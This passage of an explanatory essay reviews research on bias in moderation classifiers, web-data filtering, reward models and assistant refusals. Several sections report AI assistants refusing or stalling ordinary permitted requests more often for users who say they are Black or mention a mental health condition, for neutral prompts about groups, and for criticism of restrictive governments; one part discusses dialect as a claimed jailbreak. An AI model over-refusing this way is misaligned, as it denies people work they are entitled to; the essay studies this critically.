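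A standard training set would reduce each of these splits to one label, usually by majority vote. If four of six Black annotators would leave a post up and two would report it, the classifier learns that the post is acceptable, and the data doesn't record the two objections. If one objection were enough, the same post would be labeled hate speech.

The choice of rule also changes how accurate a classifier appears. For n-word posts by Black authors, Chance and colleagues measured a distance of 0.74 between Perspective and the annotators under majority vote, but 0.27 when one annotator's objection was enough, even though Perspective's scores were the same in both cases. Someone who thinks moderation should protect the most easily hurt member of a group will therefore judge Perspective much less harshly than someone who thinks the majority should decide.

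The annotators disagreed about the lemonade post because they were unsure what its author meant, so more context could settle that disagreement, but it couldn't resolve whether a trans person should have to see a gay man use the f-word affectionately. A platform still has to leave such a post up or take it down, but it can't defend its decision by saying it follows the community's one correct reading.

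Agreement is not always low. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang that community members helped validate, reports moderate to high agreement on whether examples were harmful. Slang includes more than slurs, which may make the task easier. Dorn and colleagues did study slurs, but they gave their annotators a detailed definition of harm and removed 88 texts on which the annotators gave opposite answers. Chance and colleagues gave no training and asked people what they personally wanted. Annotators can agree on how to apply a rule and still disagree about whether the rule is good.

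### How a language model learns to prefer standard English

Labels affect dialect in a language model's training data, long before any post is moderated. Developers first train a model on large collections of web text, after filtering out pages that look toxic, badly written or not English. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American English in 12 of these collections. It made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in 11 of them, and even less in the twelfth, which keeps only educational pages.

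One collection, C4, has versions with and without filtering by a block list of offensive words. According to the published counts, the list removes about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a program identified as African American English. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters that use models instead of word lists, and 13 were more likely to remove text in the dialect than in standard English.

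The counts depend on a program that estimates dialect from vocabulary, and it makes many mistakes on web pages. Three native speakers of the dialect checked samples from C4. Even among texts the program labeled with at least 90% confidence, they found features of the dialect in only 23%, because many pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. They thought 51% of the texts with such features were probably not written by a native speaker, and many of those looked machine-made.

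Including more text in the dialect would not necessarily make the data better. The three speakers judged that nearly 29% of the dialect text left in C4 after filtering was inappropriate for a model to generate, and the block list had removed many other texts they disliked. But they showed almost no agreement about which texts were inappropriate or stereotyped, so a filter built to suit one speaker could easily remove text another wanted to keep.

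After this stage, developers often use a reward model, a program that scores possible answers so that training can favor the better ones. It learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 such pairs, both in standard English and in a rule-based translation into African American English. On average, the models' choices matched people's preferences 4 percentage points less often in the dialect, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

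Small changes in grammar could reverse which of two answers a reward model scored higher. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a number. When the "is" and the possessive were dropped, the answer with the number scored higher. Another model scored a sympathetic answer about where to euthanize a sick dog above a refusal, but the refusal scored higher when the texts were in the dialect. These scores are used in training, and a finished assistant may behave differently. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), for example, Haq and Saldías found that dialect cues lowered refusal rates.

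All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to standard English answers than to answers translated into the dialect, even when the question was in the dialect. It's unclear how much of this is prejudice against the dialect, because the translation rules produce slightly unnatural sentences that a human reader might also score lower. On 2,365 pairs where people had written both versions, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored the dialect higher and two showed no significant difference. Many of the differences were tiny.

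It is also not obvious that the models should answer in African American English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A user can reasonably want an assistant to understand her dialect without imitating it. The models' drop in accuracy is therefore stronger evidence of harm than their preference for answers in standard English.

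### What the remedies would cost

The most common proposal is to hire annotators from the affected community, who know things crowdworkers don't, such as when a slur is used as a greeting. But Davidson and colleagues found that a classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racist activists still marked tweets in African American English as sexist almost twice as often as other tweets. Chance and colleagues' annotators had the relevant identities and still disagreed. Annotation also exposes people to abuse aimed at their own communities, and of the 54 people who filled in the screening form, 33 never completed the task.

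Another option is to give the classifier information about the author's identity, which users must disclose or software must guess. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that uses a tweet and the user's profile to estimate whether the user is LGBTQ+, then uses that estimate to detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. The system performed statistically comparably to a strong model without this step, so guessing such sensitive information did not clearly improve detection.

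Even a system that accurately predicted writers' identities would be dangerous for someone who isn't out to their family or who lives where gay sex is a crime. Chance and colleagues oppose such prediction because it supports surveillance. If users declared their identity instead, those who wanted to keep it private would lose the benefit.

A human reviewer can often use context that the author has already chosen to share, such as a caption explaining why a post contains slurs, which avoids the need for a database of identities. Boicel (2024), in *Using LLMs to Moderate Content*, discusses an Instagram post about Arabic slurs for gay men. Meta removed the post, and the Oversight Board overturned that decision. But Boicel says the case led to a yearlong debate, and no platform can spend that long on every slur. Boicel also doubts that LGBTQ+ Arabic speakers agree about when those words are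 acceptable.

With separate thresholds, a platform could require a higher score before it flags posts in a particular dialect. That could equalize false positive rates, but the platform would have to sort every post by dialect, and the program Deas and colleagues checked would often sort web pages wrongly. Outsiders who imitate the dialect to mock it would also get the more lenient threshold.

Platforms can set a separate threshold for each word without guessing a speaker's identity. Perspective scored all 100 n-word posts in Chance and colleagues' test at 0.40 or higher, so a platform that flagged every post scoring at least 0.40 would flag all of them. A higher threshold for posts containing that word would spare some friendly uses, but it would also let through hostile ones with the same scores.

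Some platforms let users set the threshold for what they see, so people who disagree about a word can each choose whether to hide it. But Chance and colleagues cite a study in which a participant objected that a switch for hiding the n-word would be a particular problem for Black users who use the word in a reclaimed way, because the switch can't distinguish their friends' posts from racists' posts. Such settings also leave the work of avoiding abuse to the people it targets.

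Sap and colleagues tested the easiest remedy, which is to tell annotators the likely dialect of each post while they label training data. Users wouldn't have to disclose anything. However, the experiment only examined the labels, so it didn't test whether a classifier trained on them would make fewer mistakes or miss more abuse.

### From a wrong label to a lost post

None of these studies observed a platform removing a post, so a false positive rate of 46% doesn't mean a platform removes 46% of acceptable posts in African American English. To estimate removals, researchers would need the platform's threshold, the share of posts that reach human reviewers, and the results of appeals.

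Researchers collected most of these tweets while they were online, so the test material lacks posts that Twitter had already deleted. One of Chance and colleagues' interviewees reported losing a Facebook Marketplace account because the word "trans" was in their bio, but nobody else can confirm the reason without Facebook's records. A collection of existing tweets also can't show what people chose not to post because they expected a filter to misclassify it.

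## Experiments on when AI assistants refuse

The classifiers in the last two sections were usually given only a text. An assistant also has evidence about its users from how they write and what they have said about themselves, and many assistants store such details from earlier conversations. An assistant's response can therefore depend on the person as well as the request.

To test whether an assistant refuses some users more than others, researchers keep the request fixed and change one detail about the user. They might send the same question twice, once from a user who says he is Black and once from a user who says he is white. A single pair of answers proves little, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt on another try. But if the assistant refuses one user clearly more often across thousands of pairs, the stated identity is almost certainly the cause, since nothing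 else differed.

Researchers have used this design to vary who asks, how they write, and which group or government the text concerns. An assistant that refuses Black users more often gives them less help on every topic, whereas one that refuses more often when a request contains the word "Black" gives less help to anyone writing about Black people, which Black writers probably do more than most.

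### What one word in a profile changes

Haq and Saldías took about 2,200 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics from a dataset based on Wikipedia. One was "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". They asked two small open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, to respond to each in one sentence.

Some prompts began with a profile saying that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others had no profile, but their instructions were in African American English or Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. A control version used standard English and no profile. Qwen never refused, so the table covers only Gemma, with 2,201 prompts in each row.

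| Version of the prompt | Soft refusals | Hard refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| User says he is white | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| User says he is Singaporean | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |
| African American English, no profile | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
| Standard English, no profile (control) | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
| Singlish, no profile | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |

The prompts in the top two rows differ by one word. Haq and Saldías estimate that saying "Black" instead of "white" raised the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points, after adjusting for some sentences being refused more often than others.

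Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were open refusals, and the white profile got more of those than any other. Nearly all the rest were soft refusals, in which Gemma typically asked the user for the full prompt, a fairly sensible reply to half a sentence. Haq and Saldías argue that the sentences were the same in every condition, so their incompleteness alone wouldn't have led Gemma to ask Black users for more text more often. They're right that the word made a difference, but this doesn't explain why.

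The researchers' explanation is that safety training has made the model cautious about identity words. If so, the Black profile should also have received more hard refusals than the white one, but it received fewer. Gemma may instead have used the profile as a clue to what the user wanted. In one answer about anarchism in Algeria, it wished the Black sales executive good luck with his sales work. A profile that suggests the user will ask about sales gives the model more reason to treat a fragment about anarchism as incomplete. However, this wouldn't explain why "Black" led to more questions from the model than "white".

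A needless question makes the user send one more message, which is much less harmful than a blocked request. The harm grows if an assistant stores the user's race in its memory and adds it to every later conversation, as Haq and Saldías fear. The user might then get worse service for months without knowing that something he once mentioned was the cause.

Details other than race can also have this effect. Haq and Saldías built on a study by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, which attached short biographies to multiple-choice questions. According to Haq and Saldías's summary, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B withheld information more often when the biography described a user with weak English, little education or a home outside the United States. These users may have the fewest other places to get an answer.

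### Does writing in dialect help?

Haq and Saldías also conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak", a way around a model's refusals. They point to the drop in refusal rates mentioned in the previous section, from 28.9% when a user says he is Black to 5.4% when he writes in African American English.

But the dialect prompts in that comparison also leave out the profile, and leaving it out has a large effect by itself. For the white user, the rate fell from 20.7% to 4.5% with no change of dialect.

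The control is a better comparison because it also has no profile. African American English received slightly more soft refusals than the control, 116 versus 95. A gap that small may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the dialect gets around refusals. A Black user of this model would probably get fewer refusals by leaving their race out of their profile, whatever dialect they write in.

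Singlish does look different, with 18 refusals of any kind compared with 100 for the control. But every Singlish prompt opened with the same instruction, so the cause could be its wording rather than the dialect. Haq and Saldías wrote the instructions with help from a language model and checked them against linguistic guides, but didn't have native speakers write them. The sentence to be completed also stayed in standard English, so someone who writes a whole message in either dialect might get quite different results.

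A low refusal rate doesn't guarantee good treatment, since a model may comply and still be biased against people who use a dialect. *Guardrails, not Guidance* (Tint, 2025) found a similar problem with queer slang in tests of models including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Prompts that assumed people were heterosexual could trigger safety mechanisms, which led to neutral or corrective answers. Responses to LGBTQ+ slang expressed more negative emotions. Counting only refusals would make these models look protective of queer users and miss the more negative responses to their slang.

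### Mentioning a mental health condition

Many assistants now work as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as web search. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested whether disclosing a mental health condition changes how such agents treat users. The test included 176 harmless tasks, each a counterpart to a malicious one.

Yildirim ran three versions of every task. The first had no information about the user. The second began with a bland biography of a project coordinator who reads, watches movies and occasionally travels. The third added one sentence to that biography: "I have a mental health condition."

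| Model | No biography | Biography | Biography and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

Opus refused 49 tasks with no biography, 67 with a biography that mentioned reading, movies and travel, and 81 when the biography also disclosed a mental health condition. The bland biography therefore added 18 refusals, and the disclosure added another 14. Without testing the bland biography, a researcher would have attributed all 32 to the disclosure. The result is consistent with the Gemma data, where any profile raised refusals far above the control.

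The extra effect of the disclosure is less certain. Yildirim describes it as modest, and although it tended to go in the same direction across models, it was not always statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a smaller follow-up with three models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic health condition did not consistently have the same effect. The results are therefore some evidence about mental health, but not about disability in general.

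It is also unclear what causes the effect. A model might treat the user as vulnerable and respond more cautiously. The words "mental health" might trigger a safety rule written for people in crisis, as may have happened to the disabled novelist. Or the biography may make the model follow its instructions less reliably. Yildirim doesn't attribute the change to stigma, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

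The high rates also reflect the choice of tasks, since a harmless counterpart to a malicious task may look suspicious even to a careful reader. And Yildirim counted a task as refused if the agent declined at any point. The results therefore don't mean that Opus 4.5 refused nearly half the ordinary requests of people with depression. The problem also wasn't universal, since with no biography Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the harmless tasks and DeepSeek 3.2 refused one.

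A user who notices the pattern can stop mentioning the condition. That works for a task like booking a train, but not for a letter asking an employer for time off to attend therapy, because the condition is the reason for the request.

### The same sentence in English and Swahili

The next experiments vary the group that a text is about, rather than the user's identity. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) combined 50 sentence openings with terms for social groups to make 4,900 English prompts, such as "A Black person is known for". They machine-translated each prompt into Swahili and asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete both versions.

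GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused nothing in either language. Of the 169 refusals, 104 were for prompts about race or ethnicity.

Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 had a refusal rate of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person". These figures are probably mislabeled. Each group had 50 openings, so each refusal adds 2 percentage points and a rate of 17.8% is impossible. The percentages do match 30, 20 and 15 refusals out of a total of 169. If the percentages are shares of all refusals, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 openings about a Black person, or 60%.

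It is unclear whether those refusals were mistakes. The prompts contain no insults, and Zhang and colleagues call them neutral, but it is hard to finish "A Black person is known for" without generalizing about Black people. A second model, used as a judge, flagged stereotypes in 43.4% of GPT-5.2's English responses. A person given the same sentence might reasonably decline to complete it. A stronger test of wrongful refusal would use requests that members of the group might make, such as help with an essay about growing up Black in a mostly white town.

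The difference between the languages is harder to defend, because the sentence should get the same response in Swahili as in English. Native speakers who checked the translations found many errors, including a wrong word for "Sikh". These errors may have kept the model from recognizing a few groups, but they are unlikely to explain why refusals fell from 169 to zero. More likely, developers do most of their safety training in English, so the model learned to react to English words.

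Swahili speakers therefore avoid the refusals but also lose any protection the refusals gave. On prompts about race, 39.2% of GPT-5.2's responses in English contained a stereotype, compared with 51.2% in Swahili. Part of that difference may arise only because a refusal contains no stereotype. If so, the English refusals prevented some stereotyped responses, but they also treated "Black person" as a term to avoid.

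### Requests for abuse

When an AI assistant refuses to write abuse, it normally protects the group that the abuse would target. Khorramrouz and Levy tested whether models protect all groups equally in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). They adapted 800 hostile requests from an existing dataset, leaving a blank for the target, and filled the blank with each of 41 groups to make 32,800 requests. They sent these to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tested Gemini twice, once with its adjustable safety filter off and once with the filter set to block only the most probable harms.

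The models refused most requests, whatever the target. In a sample of 500 responses that people checked by hand, about 86% were full refusals. But the rates varied by group:

| Attribute | Groups with high refusal rates | Groups with low refusal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men and women |
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians and French people |
| Religion | Jews and Muslims | Taoists, atheists and Christians |
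| Sexual orientation | No consistent group | Heterosexuals |

The differences were statistically significant for every model and attribute except gender in GPT-4o. Khorramrouz and Levy also combined a group that models often protected with one they protected less, as in "Mexican men". The refusal rate for the combination was usually close to the rate for the more protected group. Llama complied about twice as often as the other models.

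These models mostly gave more protection to groups that face more hatred, but the low rate for Taoists shows that protection doesn't simply follow social power. Taoists are a small minority in most countries, and presumably few people had asked a chatbot to insult them. Khorramrouz and Levy treat every difference as a bias because they think a model should judge the request, not the target. One could object that a pamphlet against transgender women is more dangerous than one against Canadians because more people are ready to act on it. This would justify extra caution for some groups, but it wouldn't justify writing the pamphlet against Canadians.

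Extra protection can also disadvantage the protected group. One request was for a dialogue in which characters belittle a group and express prejudice toward it. A bigot could want that dialogue, but so could a transgender playwright putting her own experience on stage. If a model refuses the scene more often when the target is a transgender woman than when it is a man, she will have more trouble getting help with her play than a man who writes about insults to men. Khorramrouz and Levy gave the model no reason for the request and no information about the writer, so their results don't show whether an explanation would have helped her.

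Khorramrouz and Levy also found that when a model refused a request for every group, the refusals were longest, on average, for requests that targeted men. They measured the length of the refusals but did not analyze what they said, so the longer text might contain a better explanation or only more moralizing.

### Flyers and limericks about governments

The Oversight Board's July 2026 study, the source of the Thai student's flyer in an earlier section, varied which government a text criticized. AI assistants refused 34% of requests when the text criticized the government of a restrictive place and 14% when the place was permissive. The restrictive places were Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which all actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The permissive places were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

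In March 2026, the researchers asked ten models for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about four targets in each place, such as the head of state by name and the government in general. They repeated every request five times. The models differed widely, which the averages do not show. The table shows eight of the ten.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
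| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Google made both the model that refused nothing and one that refused almost only when the target was a restrictive government, so neither a company nor its home country determines how its models refuse. GPT-5.2 refused often, but at similar rates whether or not the target government was restrictive, so a dissident could call it unhelpful but not biased toward repressive rulers.

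Across all ten models, the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 27. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, probably because the study compared only ten places.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and did the same for the king of Thailand and the Saudi crown prince, but it wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Most of the models were also more willing to write a limerick than a flyer, though a flyer may be more useful to a protester because people can use it to organize.

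Taiwan is an exception to the link between refusals and repressive law. It protects free speech, yet Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests to criticize Taiwan's authorities, compared with 47.5% for the other four permissive places. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 47.5% and 7.5%. A general tendency to refuse requests about places that often appear in news about conflict would fit these results better than a bias in Beijing's favor, since Beijing has no reason to object to a flyer against Taiwan's president. That tendency might also account for some of the refusals about China.

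The gap also disappeared for other kinds of requests. The models declined to give a yes-or-no opinion of a government or leader 41% of the time for both sets of places. They refused 94% of requests to justify or satirize violence against the authorities in permissive places and 92% of those about restrictive ones. So the models avoided writing criticism of repressive governments rather than the whole topic of those governments.

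When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to join a protest if the government was repressive. They rarely seemed to praise the government. In 57% of those answers about restrictive places, the model's reasoning included the word "risk", compared with 12% for permissive places. Protesters in Saudi Arabia face danger, and a friend might give the same warning. But the researchers sent every request from Australia, where the protest would be legal, and an assistant can warn someone about the danger without also saying there is no good reason to go.

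*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) treats the study as a serious warning for supporters of free speech and highlights the 45% refusal rate for China. Calvert contrasts the study with a proposal from the US Federal Trade Commission, which is concerned that AI companies secretly distort answers for ideological reasons. The Board had data, while all but one of the Commission's examples were hypothetical.

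Calvert is right about the value of the data, but both Calvert and the Board use the phrase "censorship-by-proxy", which suggests more than the study found. The Board has no evidence that any government asked for these refusals, and it says it cannot determine their cause. Training data, safety training and company policy could each have contributed. The cause makes no difference to the student who wants a flyer, but it does affect the remedy. Companies should disclose any government pressure, but if the models learned the pattern from their training data, companies will have nothing to disclose until somebody tests for it.

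The design limits the findings in other ways. The researchers wrote only in English, so they can't say what happens when a Thai speaker asks in Thai. They tested the underlying models rather than the apps most people use, and switched off the cloud providers' extra safety filters. They also told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly. Refusals could be more common in an ordinary app, with the filters on and without that instruction, though the app's own instructions might also make them rarer.

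The rates also apply only to the model versions tested. The Future of Free Speech found greater openness in 2025, but its requests differed from the Board's, so the two sets of results don't show a trend. To learn whether refusals have fallen, researchers need to send the same prompts to each new version. Dai and colleagues built a monitoring system for this purpose.

### From scripted prompts to real users

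Scripted prompts are good at isolating a cause. A survey of users could not have shown that a single word in a profile changed Gemma's behavior, because real users who mention their race also ask different questions in different words. But because researchers choose what to ask, scripted prompts can't show how often the cause affects real conversations.

Gemma's raw refusal rate was 8.2 percentage points higher for Black users than for white users. If one in a hundred of a man's requests resembles the test sentences, saying that he is Black would lead to about 8 extra refusals in 10,000 requests, which he would probably never notice. If he writes about race and politics for a living and half his requests resemble the test sentences, it would lead to about 410. The experiment is therefore compatible with trivial harm to most members of a group and serious harm to its writers and activists.

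Real conversations give a better idea of how common refusals are. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users send a prompt to two models and choose the better answer. A classifier labeled 2.66% of the responses as refusals on ethical grounds. These refusals won 8% of their comparisons, while normal answers won 36%. Users were more forgiving of refusals when the prompt was clearly sensitive, such as when it involved something illegal.

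The 2.66% rate is much lower than in most of the experiments, as expected when people ask about whatever they like. But the models are now old, and visitors to a site for comparing chatbots may not be typical users. Pasch's analysis also doesn't separate users by race, religion or any other identity, so the average could hide a much higher rate for some group. A vote against a refusal shows that the user disliked it, but not whether they gave up on the text.

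Working directly with a community can reveal problems that researchers wouldn't think to test for. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) describes a workshop in which 13 queer artists used GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3. The artists struggled because of norms built into the models' design. The workshop had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this trouble straight artists would also have had.

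Researchers could combine the two approaches. Members of a group could donate real requests, and researchers could send each one with and without the details that reveal who wrote it. The difference would measure the effect of identity on requests that matter to the people who made them. Researchers could also follow up with the donors to see which refused requests still led to a finished text.

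## What happens to speakers on live platforms

A post on a live platform can disappear because a classifier flagged it, another user reported it, or it broke a company rule. The author usually sees only that the post is gone. Researchers therefore rely on posts from the sites, users' descriptions of their experiences, leaked documents, and the little that companies publish.

### Telling the neighbors about racism

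The most direct study, *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* (Lee, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024), concerns posts much like Marta's report of the foreman's slur. It examined real posts from a social media platform for neighborhoods. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent large language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism, and so did human users.

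In a doctoral thesis, *Won't you be my neighbor?*, the study's first author explains the comparison in more detail. Lee (2023) used millions of posts to compare accounts of racial discrimination with accounts of bad experiences unrelated to race. For example, one neighbor might write that a man swore at her over a parking space, and another that he swore at her and told her that people of her race didn't belong on the street. If moderation penalized posts only for being unhappy, it would treat the two the same. Lee found that both algorithms and people censored the accounts of racism more.

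The comparison doesn't show why the algorithms did this. People can complain about parking without using any word that raises a toxicity score, but it's hard to report racism without mentioning race. The word-swapping tests showed that naming some groups is enough to raise a score. Many posts reporting racism probably also repeat what the other person said.

*Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (Rho, 2024) studied subtle or disguised racist remarks alongside Black users' accounts of receiving them, and checked the labels with Black workshop participants. Language models trained on these examples distinguished the remarks from the accounts with high accuracy, even though the two can share vocabulary. A platform that wants to keep reports of racism online could therefore train a model to avoid mistaking them for racist remarks.

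As in the earlier tests, a flag from one of these algorithms doesn't mean a platform removed the post, and "disproportionate" flagging can involve a small gap or a large one.

The result for human users rules out one easy remedy, which is to let the community decide instead of the algorithm. It also makes the cause harder to identify, because a flag looks the same whatever the reason for it. A neighbor who flags a report of racism may have mistaken it for an attack, which would be a failure of uptake. She may have understood it but assumed that the writer was exaggerating, which could be testimonial injustice. Or she may have believed it and not wanted to see the argument.

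Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, shows how much power such users can have. Its moderators are volunteers. An algorithm selects some of them from the most active users, and they then choose others to work with. According to VICE, moderators at one point regularly removed posts expressing any support for Black Lives Matter protests. Rutgers Bloustein School's *NextDoor Promised Changes To Make Its App Less Discriminatory* (2021) dates the complaints to the George Floyd protests of 2020. Nextdoor responded by offering the volunteers training on unconscious bias and improving its AI systems for identifying racism. The training addressed the complaint directly, but better detection of racism helps only if the system doesn't also flag the people who report it.

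Lee and colleagues then ran an experiment on bystanders. Witnessing this kind of suppression gave Black Americans a more negative view of the community and of their place in it. In Lee's thesis, people who saw such censorship also felt more alienated from the community and the platform. A removal can therefore affect people who posted nothing, if they notice it. Deleted posts leave little trace on most sites, so there may be few witnesses.

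If those witnesses then kept their own experiences to themselves, Dotson would call it smothering. The experiment shows a change in opinion, which makes smothering more likely but doesn't establish it. Rho cites earlier research in which some Black users kept their experiences of racism strictly private, especially on social media, because they feared being harassed or dismissed. These users miss what Yang, Tagore and Foucault Welles (2025) describe as the unique benefits of disclosing experiences of racism on social media.

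Lee and colleagues tested a remedy in the final part of their study. When they reframed the platform's guidelines, people across the political spectrum became less likely to silence reports of racism. Some of the flagging must therefore have come from how people understood the rules, rather than from a fixed wish to keep the subject off the site. Changing a guideline costs a platform almost nothing, but before adopting the new wording, a platform should check whether users also flag fewer real attacks. An ordinary classifier doesn't use the guidelines as input, so the new wording won't affect it, but a company that gives a language model a written policy could try the same change there.

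### Who reports losing posts

In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Oliver Haimson and colleagues surveyed people across multiple social media platforms about their removed posts and accounts. Political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported more removals than other participants, but the material removed differed greatly among the three groups.

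| Group | What platforms removed, by participants' accounts | How Haimson and colleagues characterized the removals |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Offensive or allegedly offensive posts, misinformation, posts about Covid, adult content, hate speech | Often harmful material that broke the site's rules |
| Transgender people | Posts treated as adult content despite following the rules, criticism of dominant groups such as men or white people, posts about trans or queer issues | Often within the rules or in a gray area |
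| Black people | Posts about racism and racial justice | Often within the rules or in a gray area |

A count of removals alone would have made the three groups look alike. Given what the removed posts said, the complaint of over-flagging looks much stronger for transgender and Black users than for conservatives. A conservative participant could fairly object that this comparison takes the platforms' rules as given, when the rule on Covid misinformation was what they disputed. But that objection is about what the rules should forbid, so it doesn't weaken the finding that platforms removed transgender and Black users' posts that the rules allowed.

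The survey relies on people to remember and describe posts that no longer exist. People probably remember a removal that seemed unjust better than one they deserved, and few will admit to posting hate speech. The figures also don't account for how much each person posts. Someone who loses two of 50 posts a year has a very different problem from someone who loses two of 1,000, but both would report two removals. If one group posts more often, or writes more about politics, its members could report more removals even on a platform that treated every post alike.

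Companies occasionally confirm complaints of this kind. In January 2025, Meta blamed a technical error for the removal of Facebook posts by LGBTQIA+ groups, according to an ABC News report cited in *Caught in the Filter* (Jiang, 2026). Such an admission establishes that the posts were acceptable, which a survey can't do. It doesn't show how many similar posts stayed down because no reporter covered them.

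### Guessing at hidden penalties

Users who suspect hidden moderation, popularly called shadowbanning, have no removal notice to describe. Daniel Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed and interviewed marginalized users about it in *"What are you doing, TikTok?"* (2024). Participants compared experiences, formed theories about what triggered a penalty, and tested those theories together. They described frustration, lower engagement and possible loss of income. Some changed what they posted to avoid another penalty.

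These interviews are good evidence of how suspecting a penalty affects people, but not of the penalties themselves. The participants' suspicions were plausible, though. In 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik published internal TikTok rules that told moderators to limit the reach of videos by people they thought likely to be bullied, including people with disabilities. TikTok acknowledged the policy and said it had meant to protect these users. Moderators applied the rule by looking at the person in the video, so the limits came from a written policy rather than a classifier's mistake.

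Other users try to get past the filter by disguising their words. Kendra Calhoun and Alexia Fawcett's *"They Edited Out Her Nip Nops"* (2023) treats the practice as both self-censorship and linguistic invention. TikTok users write "seggs" for "sex" and "le$bian" for "lesbian". The app's text-to-speech voice read "le$bian" as "le dollar bean", which people then began to say aloud as a joke.

Coded spelling resembles smothering, but most of the message survives, and viewers who know the code understand all of it. Among those who don't, a teenager who searches for "lesbian" may miss the video, and someone who is still learning English may not understand it. The use of these spellings also doesn't prove that TikTok penalizes the ordinary words. Some people use them because they are funny or because their friends do, and a false rumor about a filter would spread them too.

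### Arabic posts on Facebook and Instagram

Facebook's algorithms for detecting terrorist content incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time, according to internal company documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen and cited by EFF.

The leaked figure more plausibly means that 77% of the deletions were mistakes than that Facebook deleted 77% of peaceful Arabic posts. In the earlier example of a filter that screens 100,000 posts, a false positive rate of 3% would be enough to produce that figure. Terrorist posts are presumably much rarer than the one bad post in a hundred assumed there, so the real rate could have been even lower. The figure therefore shows that the filter was usually wrong when it deleted a post, but not how often an ordinary Arabic speaker lost one.

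Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to review its moderation of posts during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. The review, published in September 2022, concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression and their ability to take part in politics without discrimination. Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and proactively detected potentially violating posts at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew.

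BSR traced the gap to several causes:

- Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so it also left up more Hebrew posts that broke its rules.
- Its system did not always send Palestinian posts to reviewers who understood the dialect.
- Its rules on dangerous organizations drew on US terrorism lists, which affect Palestinians more because of the groups on them.
- A contractor's employee added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags after taking terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigades, an armed group. Al-Aqsa is also one of the holiest mosques in Islam.

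BSR found no intentional bias against Palestinians, but said that Meta's policies and practices had unintentionally biased effects. This is stronger evidence than a survey of users, because BSR could compare two languages using Meta's own data. It also shows that algorithms alone seldom fully explain biased moderation. Nobody at Meta had built a Hebrew classifier, and a person typed in the hashtag.

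Meta has also changed its threshold for hiding comments. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that the company normally hid a comment when its system was 80% certain that it was hostile. After Hamas attacked Israel that month, Meta lowered the figure to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. Meta was therefore more likely to hide a harmless comment from a Palestinian user than the same comment from a user elsewhere, though it may have had good reason to fear incitement at the time.

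Human Rights Watch collected reports of suppression on Instagram and Facebook in October and November 2023. Of the 1,050 cases it reviewed, 1,049 involved peaceful content in support of Palestine. The cases show that many wrongful removals took place, in more than 60 countries. They are weak evidence of how suppression was divided between the two sides, because the organization had asked for reports and its request may have reached few supporters of Israel.

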